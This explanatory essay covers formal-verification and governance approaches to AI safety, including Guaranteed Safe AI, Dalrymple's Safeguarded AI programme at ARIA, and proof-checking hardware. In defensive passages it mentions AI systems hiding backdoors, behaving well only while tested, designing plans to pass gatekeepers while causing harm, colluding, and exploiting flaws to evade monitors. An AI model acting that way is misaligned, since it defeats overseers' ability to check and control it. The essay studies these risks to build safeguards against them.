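# Formal guarantees and governance approaches to AI alignment

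## What does it mean to guarantee that an AI system is safe?

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers must show, by mathematical argument, that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Its supporters want powerful AI to meet the kind of standard that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and brought together several proposals that had developed separately. The seventeen researchers behind the paper include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. The technical side of the idea comes from the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, but the approach also needs institutions to choose the limits and stop any system that lacks the required evidence.

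### Proving something about a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property. For example, the beginners' guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, uses a short program named Abs that returns the absolute value of a whole number x. If x is less than zero, the program returns −x; otherwise it returns x. The programmer then adds a line stating what must be true of the answer, such as that it is never negative. This line is the specification, and Dafny tries to prove that it holds for every whole number x.

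A short proof shows that Abs never returns a negative number. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is above zero. Otherwise, it returns x itself, which is zero or more. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs without anyone having to run the program. A tester could run Abs on 3, −3, 0 and a million other numbers and know the results for those numbers, but would have only a reasonable expectation about the next one.

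Even if the proof is correct, the specification may be too weak. If it requires only that the answer never be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. The Dafny guide rules out this program by also requiring that the answer equal either x or −x.

The proof may also assume a different machine from the one that runs the program. Dafny's whole numbers can be any size, but most programming languages store a number in a fixed amount of memory. An ordinary Java integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. According to OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a request to add a safer version to Java's standard library, the existing absolute-value function returns a negative number for that input. The proof is still correct for numbers of unlimited size, but it doesn't apply to Java's integers. Random testing would probably miss the problem too,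 since a million random inputs have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of including the bad one.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Dafny verifies Abs without help, but proofs about large programs have taken experts enormous labour, because a person or machine searching for a proof must choose among many possible moves at each step. With ten plausible moves at each of fifty steps, there are 10^50 possible sequences, and very few of them end in a proof.

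Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one. A fully written-out formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker confirms each statement in turn, so a proof with fifty steps takes fifty checks. Similarly, it takes some searching to find which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but only one multiplication to confirm that 83 and 97 do.

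A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a small, trusted program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to read in full. This is useful for AI because a very capable system can search for the proof even if nobody understands its workings or trusts its motives. If it submits a bogus proof, some step will not follow and the checker will reject it. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their whole case on the fact that a machine cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it becomes. Their practical version of the idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys stated rules.

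Users still have to trust the checker, the hardware it runs on, the rules of logic and, above all, the statement being proved. An untrusted prover cannot fake a proof of the agreed statement. But if the statement has a loophole, as "never negative" did, a capable prover may produce a system that satisfies it as written but defeats its purpose.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The specification for Abs covers only the program's input and output, but safety depends mostly on what happens afterwards. Whether a command to open a valve is dangerous depends on the pipes, the pressure and who is standing nearby, none of which appears in the command.

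Guaranteed Safe AI therefore needs a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification, which states mathematically which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. For the valve, the model would describe how pressure moves through the plant, the specification might allow at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that the pressure exceeds a certain limit, and the verifier would have to establish that the AI system at the controls meets this specification. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a British government research programme, offers a far more ambitious specification, which requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done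 nothing.

Under the 2024 definition, an AI system is Guaranteed Safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a specification, a verifier and a world model that meet certain conditions. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, should allow for too much rather than too little. The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI system, which may remain a black box.

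Dalrymple and colleagues also state their definition in symbols. A policy π is the rule the system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set to allow for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't responsibly be given a single probability. The specification ψ assigns the pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system meets the definition if V(π, m) falls within a permissible range.

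That formula doesn't refer to the real world, so every guarantee of this kind is relative to the model and the specification, just as the proof about Abs was relative to ideal numbers. A simple calculation from the same paper shows how much a faulty model can weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps into the future, and there is reason to think the model goes wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system should then meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, that is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε comes from evidence and judgement, not from a proof.

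Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough to support such a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, but it gives outsiders a better chance of noticing if it is false.

The word "guarantee" also covers assurances of quite different strength. A proof in the strict sense shows that a violation cannot happen within the model. A sound bound is an upper limit that the true probability of failure, within the model, never exceeds, so a bound of one in 10,000 may overstate the risk but cannot understate it. An estimate that merely converges gets closer to the right answer as computation grows, but its accuracy is not guaranteed when the computation stops. For example, if a system fails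 in one run out of 5,000 and an analyst simulates 1,000 runs, there is about an 82% chance that none of them fails and the estimated risk is zero. More runs would eventually correct this, but the decision to deploy may come sooner.

Bengio pursues converging guarantees in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He is most concerned that the AI system will miss a plausible theory of harm altogether, because an estimate based on the system's own theories will not reveal the gap. The 2024 definition accepts converging estimates as well as proofs and sound bounds. But in their ranking of verifiers by strength, Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a sound bound or, at least, a way to measure how much the method has not yet covered. The word "guarantee" alone is therefore a poor guide to how much assurance a system has.

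### The case against relying on tests alone

When the 2024 proposals appeared, AI developers relied mainly on testing to decide whether a model was fit for release. In an evaluation, they put a finite set of prompts to the model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst answers they can. Dalrymple objects that the results are lopsided. A test that turns up a problem proves there is one, while a test that turns up nothing gives very little confidence, because users will write prompts that nobody tried and will build the model into larger programs that call it over and over. He would prefer a bound that holds for every starting condition C in an infinite family I of plausible ones:

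for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

This is the same "for every" that the proof about Abs delivered, now with a probability attached.

Dalrymple and colleagues add cases in which testing can miss unsafe behaviour. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. A system might also recognise the signs of a test and behave well until it is over. They do accept experience as some evidence of safety, and say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without anyone having to intervene, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. That bound is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering a million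 miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the result supports only a rate below about three per million. The inference also stops being valid when conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

Their historical argument is about bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, roughly a sixtyfold improvement. The figures make it plausible that a field does much better once it can calculate how its structures will behave, but they do not isolate theory as the cause. Better steel, regular inspection and building codes arrived over the same period, and a collapse rate for new bridges may not be comparable with a modern rate for all bridges. Bridge engineers also relied on approximate models, wide safety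 margins and materials testing rather than proofs of the kind Dafny produces, so the analogy supports modelling more than formal proof. It also leaves out adversaries. Hackers study a system for weak points, and a capable AI system might do the same.

Tests are still useful, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio that includes them. With some analysis, we can conclude more from test results. Testing might show, for example, that each of two safeguards fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If we make one more assumption about the world, that the two fail independently, then both fail together at most once in a million uses.

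### Why institutions come into it

A verifier may establish that the chance of a disaster is below one in 10,000, but the people who would bear the risk should decide whether that is low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a risk curve, which gives a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. They also suggest that above some threshold of danger, the developer should have to show that a system stays under the curve.

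Somebody must also inspect the assumptions. In other safety-critical industries, developers who make a probabilistic case for safety have to write down every premise it needs, which the regulator and the public can then dispute. Outsiders can similarly dispute a world model and a specification, provided they can read them. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the models, no matter how much of the drafting AI systems do.

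Certificates may also help here because they require little trust. Two rival states could each run the checker themselves, and Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the nuclear treaties that became possible partly because each side could verify what the other was doing. But a certificate that a particular program meets a particular specification cannot show that the other side is running that program, or that it has no other program elsewhere.

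Finally, somebody needs the power to block a system that fails the check, because a company in a hurry can ignore the result unless a law or a physical barrier stops it. Tegmark and Omohundro model their proposal on drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug. In their version, society would still agree on the standards, but hardware would enforce them automatically by running only proven code.

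### From open agencies to Guaranteed Safe AI

The line of proposals begins with Eric Drexler's open agency model, which was circulating by 2022 and was posted in February 2023. It divides the work of proposing, criticising and carrying out plans among separate AI systems instead of giving it all to a single opaque agent. On 20 December 2022, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, built on Drexler's ideas in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His plan adds a formal world model, mathematical checking of the AI system's policy against that model, and a review by stakeholders before deployment. In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called for proofs throughout software and hardware, along with provable contracts, which are formal rules that secure devices check before they act. In February 2024, Dalrymple set out the Safeguarded AI programme for the UK's Advanced Research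 and Invention Agency (ARIA), built around a gatekeeper that lets an AI system's output take effect only if it passes verification. Later that month, Bengio proposed an AI system that considers many plausible theories of the world and rejects an action if any of them predicts serious harm. In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues combined these proposals with older work on verified and provably beneficial AI under the name Guaranteed Safe AI.

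## How was the Safeguarded AI plan meant to work, and what became of it?

Dalrymple would have preferred AI systems that people could trust as they trust a person of good character, but he doubted that anyone would learn to build them before very powerful AI arrived. His plan, in a 2022 post signed "davidad", therefore had a more limited goal: an AI system that could help people end the "acute risk period" without creating worse dangers. This period is the years in which one badly behaved AI system, built by anyone, could cause a global catastrophe. He saw the defensive system as a stopgap that would give researchers time to work on the harder problem of values.

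The Open Agency Architecture assigns three jobs to separate components. Some learn how the world works and what people want, others plan, and others act in real time. Dalrymple cited MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that plans using a model it has learned, as evidence that this separation need not make a system weak. In 2024 he revised the plan and renamed it Safeguarded AI. He replaced the 2022 version's single top-level policy, which acted across the planet, with many gatekeepers, each guarding one application, but the steps stayed much the same.

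### One decision on a power grid

The balancing of electricity grids was among the early demonstrations that Dalrymple proposed in his 2024 thesis. Imagine half past five on a winter evening in Britain. The wind is dropping, and 400,000 electric cars are charging at 7 kilowatts each, which adds up to 2.8 gigawatts. An AI controller could pause all the cars for an hour, or it could pause half of them and start a gas plant. (These figures, and the others in this example, are invented.)

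Most of the work happens long before that evening. Language models close to human ability read scientific papers, network records and meter data, and draft a world model of the grid in a formal language. Engineers review each addition much as programmers review code changes, and a version-control system records who approved what and where reviewers disagree. Other AI models test the draft for weak spots by generating scenarios that it allows but that an engineer would find very surprising. In one scenario, all 400,000 cars might start charging again at half past six without any jump in demand. An engineer would spot the mistake and add the jump to the model.

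Even after careful review, nobody knows how many drivers will override the pause because they need their cars. The model can therefore include every override rate from zero to 30% without treating any one as more likely than another. The formal definition of Guaranteed Safe AI allows for this kind of uncertainty, which is called Knightian uncertainty.

The people affected then negotiate limits. The grid operator, the regulator and consumer groups might agree that the chance of a blackout over the next day must stay below 1 in 100,000. Language models help them state these limits formally, then search for outcomes that satisfy the wording but the same people would hate. For example, a controller could prevent blackouts by leaving every car with an empty battery at seven in the morning, so the group adds a minimum charge for each car.

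Next, developers train a controller inside the world model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A simulator searches for ways each candidate could go wrong and feeds those cases back into training. After training, the verifier searches for the worst case the model allows. Suppose that pausing every car carries a blackout risk of 1 in 1,000,000 if no driver overrides, but 1 in 2,000 if 30% do. An analyst who gave the first case a probability of 99% and the second 1% would calculate an overall risk of about 1 in 167,000 and accept the plan. The verifier has no such probabilities, so it uses the 1 in 2,000 and rejects the plan. Pausing half the cars and starting the gas plant has a worst case of 1 in 150,000, which passes.

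An AI system can submit that bound with a proof certificate. One kind in Dalrymple's list, the barrier certificate, gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in any blackout, and its average must not rise from one moment to the next, whichever override rate turns out to be true. If the score at half past five is 1/150,000, the chance of a blackout is at most that, because a higher chance would push the average up. Finding a suitable score may take an enormous search. The checker only has to confirm the three conditions, though even that could take a lot of computation on a large grid.

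Several controllers may pass, with different effects on bills, emissions and drivers. A bargaining solver calculates how well each stakeholder would do under each controller, then chooses one for which no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. Stakeholders then receive a report comparing the chosen controller with deploying nothing, and decide by an agreed voting rule whether to go ahead.

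The controller is now deployed for the evening in question. The gatekeeper allows the half-pause because the certificate covers it, and a runtime monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If 45% of drivers override the pause, the grid is outside the conditions the proof covers, and the system switches to a backup controller. The backup might run more gas plants, and it performs less well but meets the specification in a wider range of conditions. When the deployment period ends, the controller shuts down, and its owners can revise the model and the limits before authorising another deployment.

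The AI systems that help with this work may be untrustworthy, and the workflow limits what they can do. The modellers produce only formal text, which people read before anyone relies on it. The proof-finders can affect how quickly a proof is found, but they can't make the checker accept an invalid one. Dalrymple agreed with Drexler that using large ensembles of AI systems could make collusion among them very unlikely, but he thought two unconstrained superintelligent systems playing against each other would almost certainly collude.

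### The four hypotheses

The 2022 post lists four conditions for success. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, explains them in plainer language.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people can build, with AI's help, a world model accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can understand it as well as they understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie compare the model to a mixture of Google Earth and two video games, *GTA 4* and *Kerbal Space Program*. It would include quantum chemistry and everything at larger scales, but not particle physics, on the grounds that an AI system that passes verification would avoid risky physics experiments. Critics dispute whether any such model can be accurate enough.

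Deontic sufficiency is Dalrymple's hypothesis that an AI system could make human survival very likely by keeping a certain set of features of events near zero. He supposes that these features are simple enough for people to understand and that a system could limit them with technology within reach. He compares this to protecting someone's hearing by keeping music below 80 decibels, which requires no knowledge of music. He hoped to define most of the limits as rules against crossing boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and its surroundings. These rules would forbid violence and pandemics, but they would not help with cancer, which begins inside the boundary.

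According to the model-checking feasibility hypothesis, developers will be able to train AI systems on which a formally verified checker can place reliable bounds. The hypothesis also requires the method to arrive soon enough for a coalition able to carry out the plan to prefer it to the alternatives.

The last of the four, the time-bounded optimisation thesis, says that developers can train highly capable systems to work towards a deadline and then stop, so that nobody becomes locked into the systems' decisions. Developers could make the reward turn negative after a set time unless the system has shut down properly. Dalrymple describes this as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button, and said he was fairly confident that it would work. In the 2022 post, the time limit for the top-level policy is decades, whereas Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example, with about a minute for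 the narrow systems under it. The length of the time limit affects the other hypotheses, because Dalrymple was optimistic about finding safety limits that would protect people for a few weeks, but Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on the same safety limits for decades could be risky.

Dalrymple found each of the four hypotheses quite plausible and thought the plan would work if all were true. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, all four would hold only about 24% of the time. He added that any failure would show up before deployment, so an attempt would end in "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, where failure means that no proof is found and nothing gets deployed. It is less convincing for the world model and the limits, because a proof can succeed even if the model leaves out something important. Reviewers would then have to notice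 the omission, or the runtime monitor would have to catch its effects in time.

### Soares and Dalrymple on the kind of optimisation required

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated part of the plan as a puzzle. The task is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, with no other significant effect on the world. Any AI system able to do this could also do a great deal else. The hope is to write a logical statement, covering a set of world models, that a policy completes the task and does nothing else of importance. Proving the statement for some policy would then provide a safe way to do the task.

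The plan depends on how broad that set of models is. In the comments on davidad's post, Soares explained that for any hostile policy, the set must contain at least one model that exposes the harm the policy tries to hide, so that the policy fails in the worst case. But the set cannot be so broad that every policy fails. On the grid, a model in which all the power stations break down at once would rule out every controller. Soares thought that much of the plan's difficulty lay in finding a set between these extremes.

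He concluded from this that, if such sets exist, somebody should be able to build a toy example in which only the policies that pass are doing a new, milder kind of optimisation. These policies would neither keep replacing their best plan with a better one nor simply accept the first plan that is good enough. Accepting the first good-enough plan is dangerous because a gatekeeper accepts anything that meets the specification, including a plan that a hostile system has designed to pass while doing harm in a way the model leaves out. As Soares understood it, Dalrymple agreed that a toy example should be possible and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

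Soares had also objected to Drexler's earlier proposal to split an AI system into separate services. He argued that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would be powerful enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. Dalrymple answered that in his architecture the powerful component does the planning, and that formal specifications and model checking direct it. He accepted that he was avoiding the central problem, if that problem was how to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever.

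Another comment in the thread defined the central problem more narrowly, as building a system that, without killing its makers, gains understanding they lack in whatever fields an impressive task requires. It warned of a shell game, in which the part that has large effects on the world keeps moving out of view. Dalrymple replied that the modelling stage would mostly gather science people already understand, and that the plan needs ingenuity much faster than a human's only in engineering. This reply locates the dangerous part, but it places a heavy demand on the world model, which must give correct answers about designs that no human has thought of.

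Soares remained sceptical that the technical hopes would work out. Kolly and Segerie report that he still thought Dalrymple was unusual in having a plan that might be feasible if those hopes did work out.

### The coalition and its price

No single company could carry out the 2022 plan. Kolly and Segerie expected it to take so much time and money that the major AI developers would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year. They also thought it would require AI systems very close to human-level general intelligence, so that a small error in timing or one developer refusing to join could ruin it.

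Dalrymple thought bargaining would give rivals a reason to join. Each member of the coalition would state its own goals, and could also supply its own world model, and the solver would look for a policy that every member preferred to the status quo. This works only if leaders believe a race might end in catastrophe even for the winner. He also thought different developers were good at different parts of the architecture, which would suit a programme shared among many companies and countries, like the International Space Station. His roadmap called for developers to make commitments by 2025 if possible and by 2028 at the latest, and for an international consortium to be in place by 2029. The hardest political questions stayed open, including which countries, religions or future generations would count as stakeholders and how much weight each would get.

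Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's view that building the world model would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which cost several billion dollars to build. They offer some support for the idea that large models are achievable, noting that games studios had already built *Microsoft Flight Simulator* and that the plan would have AI systems extract the relevant science from about two million papers.

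One commenter doubted the estimate. Even if the only requirement were that a screen correctly shows which programs are running on a computer, an AI system might break it by exploiting an undiscovered flaw. The model seemingly must either include every such flaw or rest on hardware and software proved correct. Doing this for all the computers that matter could cost more than a particle accelerator. It would be cheaper for the model to reject any action that might exploit an unknown flaw, but then the AI system may not be able to do much useful work. Dalrymple gave no budget with the estimate, so it is best taken as a guess about scale.

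The 2024 thesis put the case for cooperation into a small game. Two rivals each choose between safe designs and mainstream AI. Safe designs yield only a fraction *a* of the mainstream value for the first *T* years, and the full value after that. Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33% a year, the American interest rate when he wrote. On a simple reading of these assumptions, a rival that chooses safe designs keeps this share of the total value:

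a(1 − γ^T) + γ^T, where γ = 1/1.0533

He thought people currently expected safe designs to take 30 years and to deliver 3% of the value in the meantime. The formula then gives about 23%, at which neither side in his model wants to cooperate. After a successful programme, they might expect 13 years and 6%, which gives about 54%. Cooperation then becomes rational for each side as long as the other cooperates too. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter wait, since doubling the early value alone would raise the share only from 23% to 26%. Fast progress in mainstream AI could therefore weaken the case for cooperation.

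### ARIA's first programme

ARIA gave Dalrymple £59m to test a smaller version of the plan. He divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to address an objection from sceptics.

| Technical area in 2024 | What sceptics say | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages, software and a proof checker | Nobody can put real-world safety into precise mathematical terms | ARIA enlarged it and renamed it "Tooling" |
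| Machine learning: AI systems that write models, find proofs and train controllers | Training a system that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, before choosing a team for the main phase |
| Applications: working systems in particular industries | Nobody would use such systems even if they existed | The second phase for physical industries never opened, and cybersecurity took its place |

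For the scaffolding, Dalrymple wanted a single mathematical language in which engineers could combine differential equations, random processes and many other kinds of model, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model, for example, would change demand in a power-grid model. The machine-learning area needed more secrecy, because a recipe for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications would also help people who wanted to misuse them. He therefore planned to award £18m to one UK organisation with excellent cybersecurity and a board devoted to the public benefit.

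The demonstrations were to come from fields where the science is largely settled, the system is predictable in principle, and operators already have a working method to compare against. Candidates included power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. Dalrymple wanted at least one system that performed better and more reliably than existing operations, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

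After the thesis was first published in February 2024, he revised it and moved the funding call for applications earlier, so that people who understood each industry could influence the tools. He also relaxed the standard of proof. Originally he asked for sound bounds, but in the revision he also allowed converging estimates if their makers trained them against adversarial cases.

The first application projects had received funding by April 2025. One of them, SAGEflex, was to coordinate the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that a net-zero British grid would add (University of Oxford, 2025).

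### The change of course

Up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18m, but ARIA called off the competition close to the deadline. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and results from evaluations by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the skills the £18m was meant to develop would soon appear without ARIA's help, which made a specialist team much less valuable. He told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

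This reasoning is stronger for some of the cancelled work than for the rest. The team was meant to build AI systems that help experts write world models, reason consistently about them, verify safety, and train controllers that are easy to verify. AI companies have their own reasons to improve at modelling, reasoning and writing proofs. They have less reason to train a power-grid controller whose behaviour a checker can bound, and the interview doesn't explain who else would do that.

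In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical industries, which was meant to show that people could use powerful AI through gatekeepers with much less risk than through a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A dual-use system can do serious harm as well as good. First-phase projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few might be extended.

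Dalrymple then became the programme's technical advisor. Nora Ammann, who had been Safeguarded AI's technical specialist since before its launch, took over as programme director. ARIA presented the handover as Dalrymple's own decision and told the teams building the tools that their contracts and objectives would not change.

Ammann gave another reason for the new direction in her revised thesis of May 2026. The original programme was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She judged that an international consensus on this had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead of relying on the cooperative outcome of Dalrymple's game.

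The new thesis moves the £18m to the toolkit and describes a different bottleneck, which is that AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it. Ammann wants equally large numbers of agents to produce the proofs. The toolkit would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, let many agents explore different lines of proof in parallel, and accept a new entry only if its proof passes the checker. Human reviewers would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because proof-checking can't catch errors in those. Gatekeepers, which would combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup, are now one possible product. World models remain in the plan, and the theorists are still looking for a common language to write them in.

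Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and the method has already worked on a small scale. Between 2012 and 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA ran the HACMS programme, which built formally verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter that can carry a crew. Expert attackers failed to break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Ammann argues in her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that the speed at which AI now finds software flaws helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders then need time to install each repair. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. She adds that getting the specification and the assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

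ARIA set aside £20m for this work, slightly more than the cancelled machine-learning award. The funded teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they produce.

### Results from the first phase

ARIA highlights one project from the first phase, SAILS, in which a start-up named HASH leads a study of pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified and validated the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

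These results are useful for the start of the workflow, since they suggest that a small team can get specialists to describe a complicated industry precisely enough for someone to model it, and that at least some companies are interested. They do not include a trained controller with a verified limit on its risk, which the second phase would have had to deliver.

The theoretical work has a longer timeline. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the theory projects as closed and others as still active. Together, the teams are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. In May 2026, Ammann still described this as something the programme aimed to deliver. Some of the mathematics has been published, including an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead funded projects,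 on combining proofs about the stability of a system's parts into a proof about the whole. Engineers would need something like this for a power grid, which is too large to verify in one piece.

The 2023 roadmap began with the kind of toy example Soares wanted. It proposed a simple world modelled on the video game *Super Mario*, with sets of probabilities in place of single ones, followed by a model of a smart grid. Neither ARIA's account of the first phase nor the 2026 thesis reports such a demonstration. Its absence is a weakness, because the plan depends heavily on whether a set of models can exclude harmful policies without excluding useful ones, and a toy example could have tested this with little effort.

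The cybersecurity work has just begun. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It has also reopened the call on a rolling basis and expects to choose three to six more teams, with about £2.5m to £3.5m each.

### What the events refute and what they leave untested

ARIA's decisions count most heavily against the idea that access to dangerous AI would stay restricted. A gatekeeper protects the public from a dangerous capability only if there is no easier way to reach it. For example, a company might offer a powerful model for designing chemical processes only through a gatekeeper that blocks anything toxic, but this does little good if anyone can use a similar model through an ordinary chat service. A grid operator would still benefit from a controller with a verified limit on its risk, because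 the operator wants the controller to be reliable and has no reason to bypass the gatekeeper. ARIA's decisions therefore undermine the claim that gatekeepers would protect the whole world from misuse, but they leave the case for using them in particular industries largely unaffected.

The prospects for international agreement are harder to assess. Ammann is close to the work, and her forecast that an agreement is unlikely to come in time for the programme may well be right, but one could still come later. Whether companies and states would ever require such proofs depends on much more than ARIA's experience.

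The sceptics' claim about cost remains untested. ARIA stopped the competition before anyone could try to train a controller that was both verified and better than existing ones, so the cancellation is not evidence that the task is impossible or too expensive. Adoption in physical industries, which the second phase of applications was meant to demonstrate, is also untested.

None of the four hypotheses from 2022 has had a real test either. Even complete success in the original programme would have provided little evidence about scientific sufficiency, because the demonstrations were to come from fields with settled science and good measurements, and a model of the British grid is a small fraction of what the 2022 plan required. The cybersecurity projects will provide evidence about how well AI systems find proofs. But stating which messages a firewall may let through is much easier than stating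 what would keep humanity safe. The projects also verify software that people can inspect, whereas the 2022 plan required model checking of large neural networks.

Dalrymple had predicted that if the plan failed, it would be because one of its hypotheses turned out to be false. Instead, AI progress overtook the plan before the hypotheses could be tested. The same progress produced AI systems good enough to help build the models and find the proofs, which the plan had always needed.

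Ammann's thesis still assumes that people can use such systems without trusting them blindly, but she concedes that their usefulness depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she has not yet decided whether the tools will be good enough by then to justify another funding call for applications.

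## Could hardware refuse to run anything unproven?

Tegmark and Omohundro propose making a gatekeeper harder to bypass by building the check into hardware. If every powerful chip ran only programs that carry a proof, a careless company or a malicious user with a downloaded model could not run the model without one.

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant system" for any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. Proof-carrying code is the software version. Necula's original work enforced modest rules, such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to enforce far more demanding rules, now that AI can help find the proofs. Provably compliant hardware is a device that obeys a provable contract, such as a chip, a drone or a chip factory. Meta-contracts govern how people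 create and change contracts. They might set out a voting procedure for amendments or require every contract to follow local law. At the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values, which would be much harder to write down than a voting procedure.

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. They would then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories and supply chains that produce them.

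### One program arrives at a chip

Suppose a delivery company rents time on a controlled chip to run a program that plans drone routes. The chip's contract says that the program may send data only to the company's two servers, must stop after 30 days, and may run only in one named data centre. (The example is invented, but Tegmark and Omohundro suggest contracts with expiry dates, location limits and minimal access rights.)

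The company sends the code and its proof together. The chip first computes a digital fingerprint of the code and compares it with the fingerprint named in the proof. Without this step, someone could attach a valid proof about a harmless program to a different program. The chip then confirms that it has the current contract by checking the digital signatures of the people with authority to change it.

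Next, the proof checker goes through the proof line by line. The proof might show that the program contains four instructions that send data, and that each can send only to one of two fixed addresses. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof language whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. At a million steps per second, a checker would get through a 60-million-step proof in a minute. The chip can store the result and skip this stage on later runs.

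A proof about the code can't establish the date or the chip's location, so the chip also reads a clock and a location sensor. If every check passes, the program runs. The contract could also require a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, so that the program stops soon after the regulator stops sending them.

A month later, the developers add a feature that sends crash reports to a third server. One of the sending instructions now uses an address that isn't on the list, so no valid proof exists and the chip blocks the program, even though the crash reports are harmless. The company must remove the feature or ask for a new contract, which the meta-contract might allow if both the regulator and the data centre sign it.

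The version that passed could still plan a route that endangers people on the ground, because the chip's contract covers only data, time and place. A separate contract in the drones would have to prevent that. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose networks of contracts, so that a terrorist group using AI to spread a virus would face checks at the data centre, in the laboratory and at the drones.

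Some rules are much easier to prove than others. One commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the whole approach, accepted that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the commenter saw no way to specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server through a series of ordinary requests. The proof would need to cover every system the program might contact. Omohundro replied that he aims to make the infrastructure safe against attack, which means proving the server correct instead. This makes the specification manageable, but the protection then depends on replacing a great deal of existing software.

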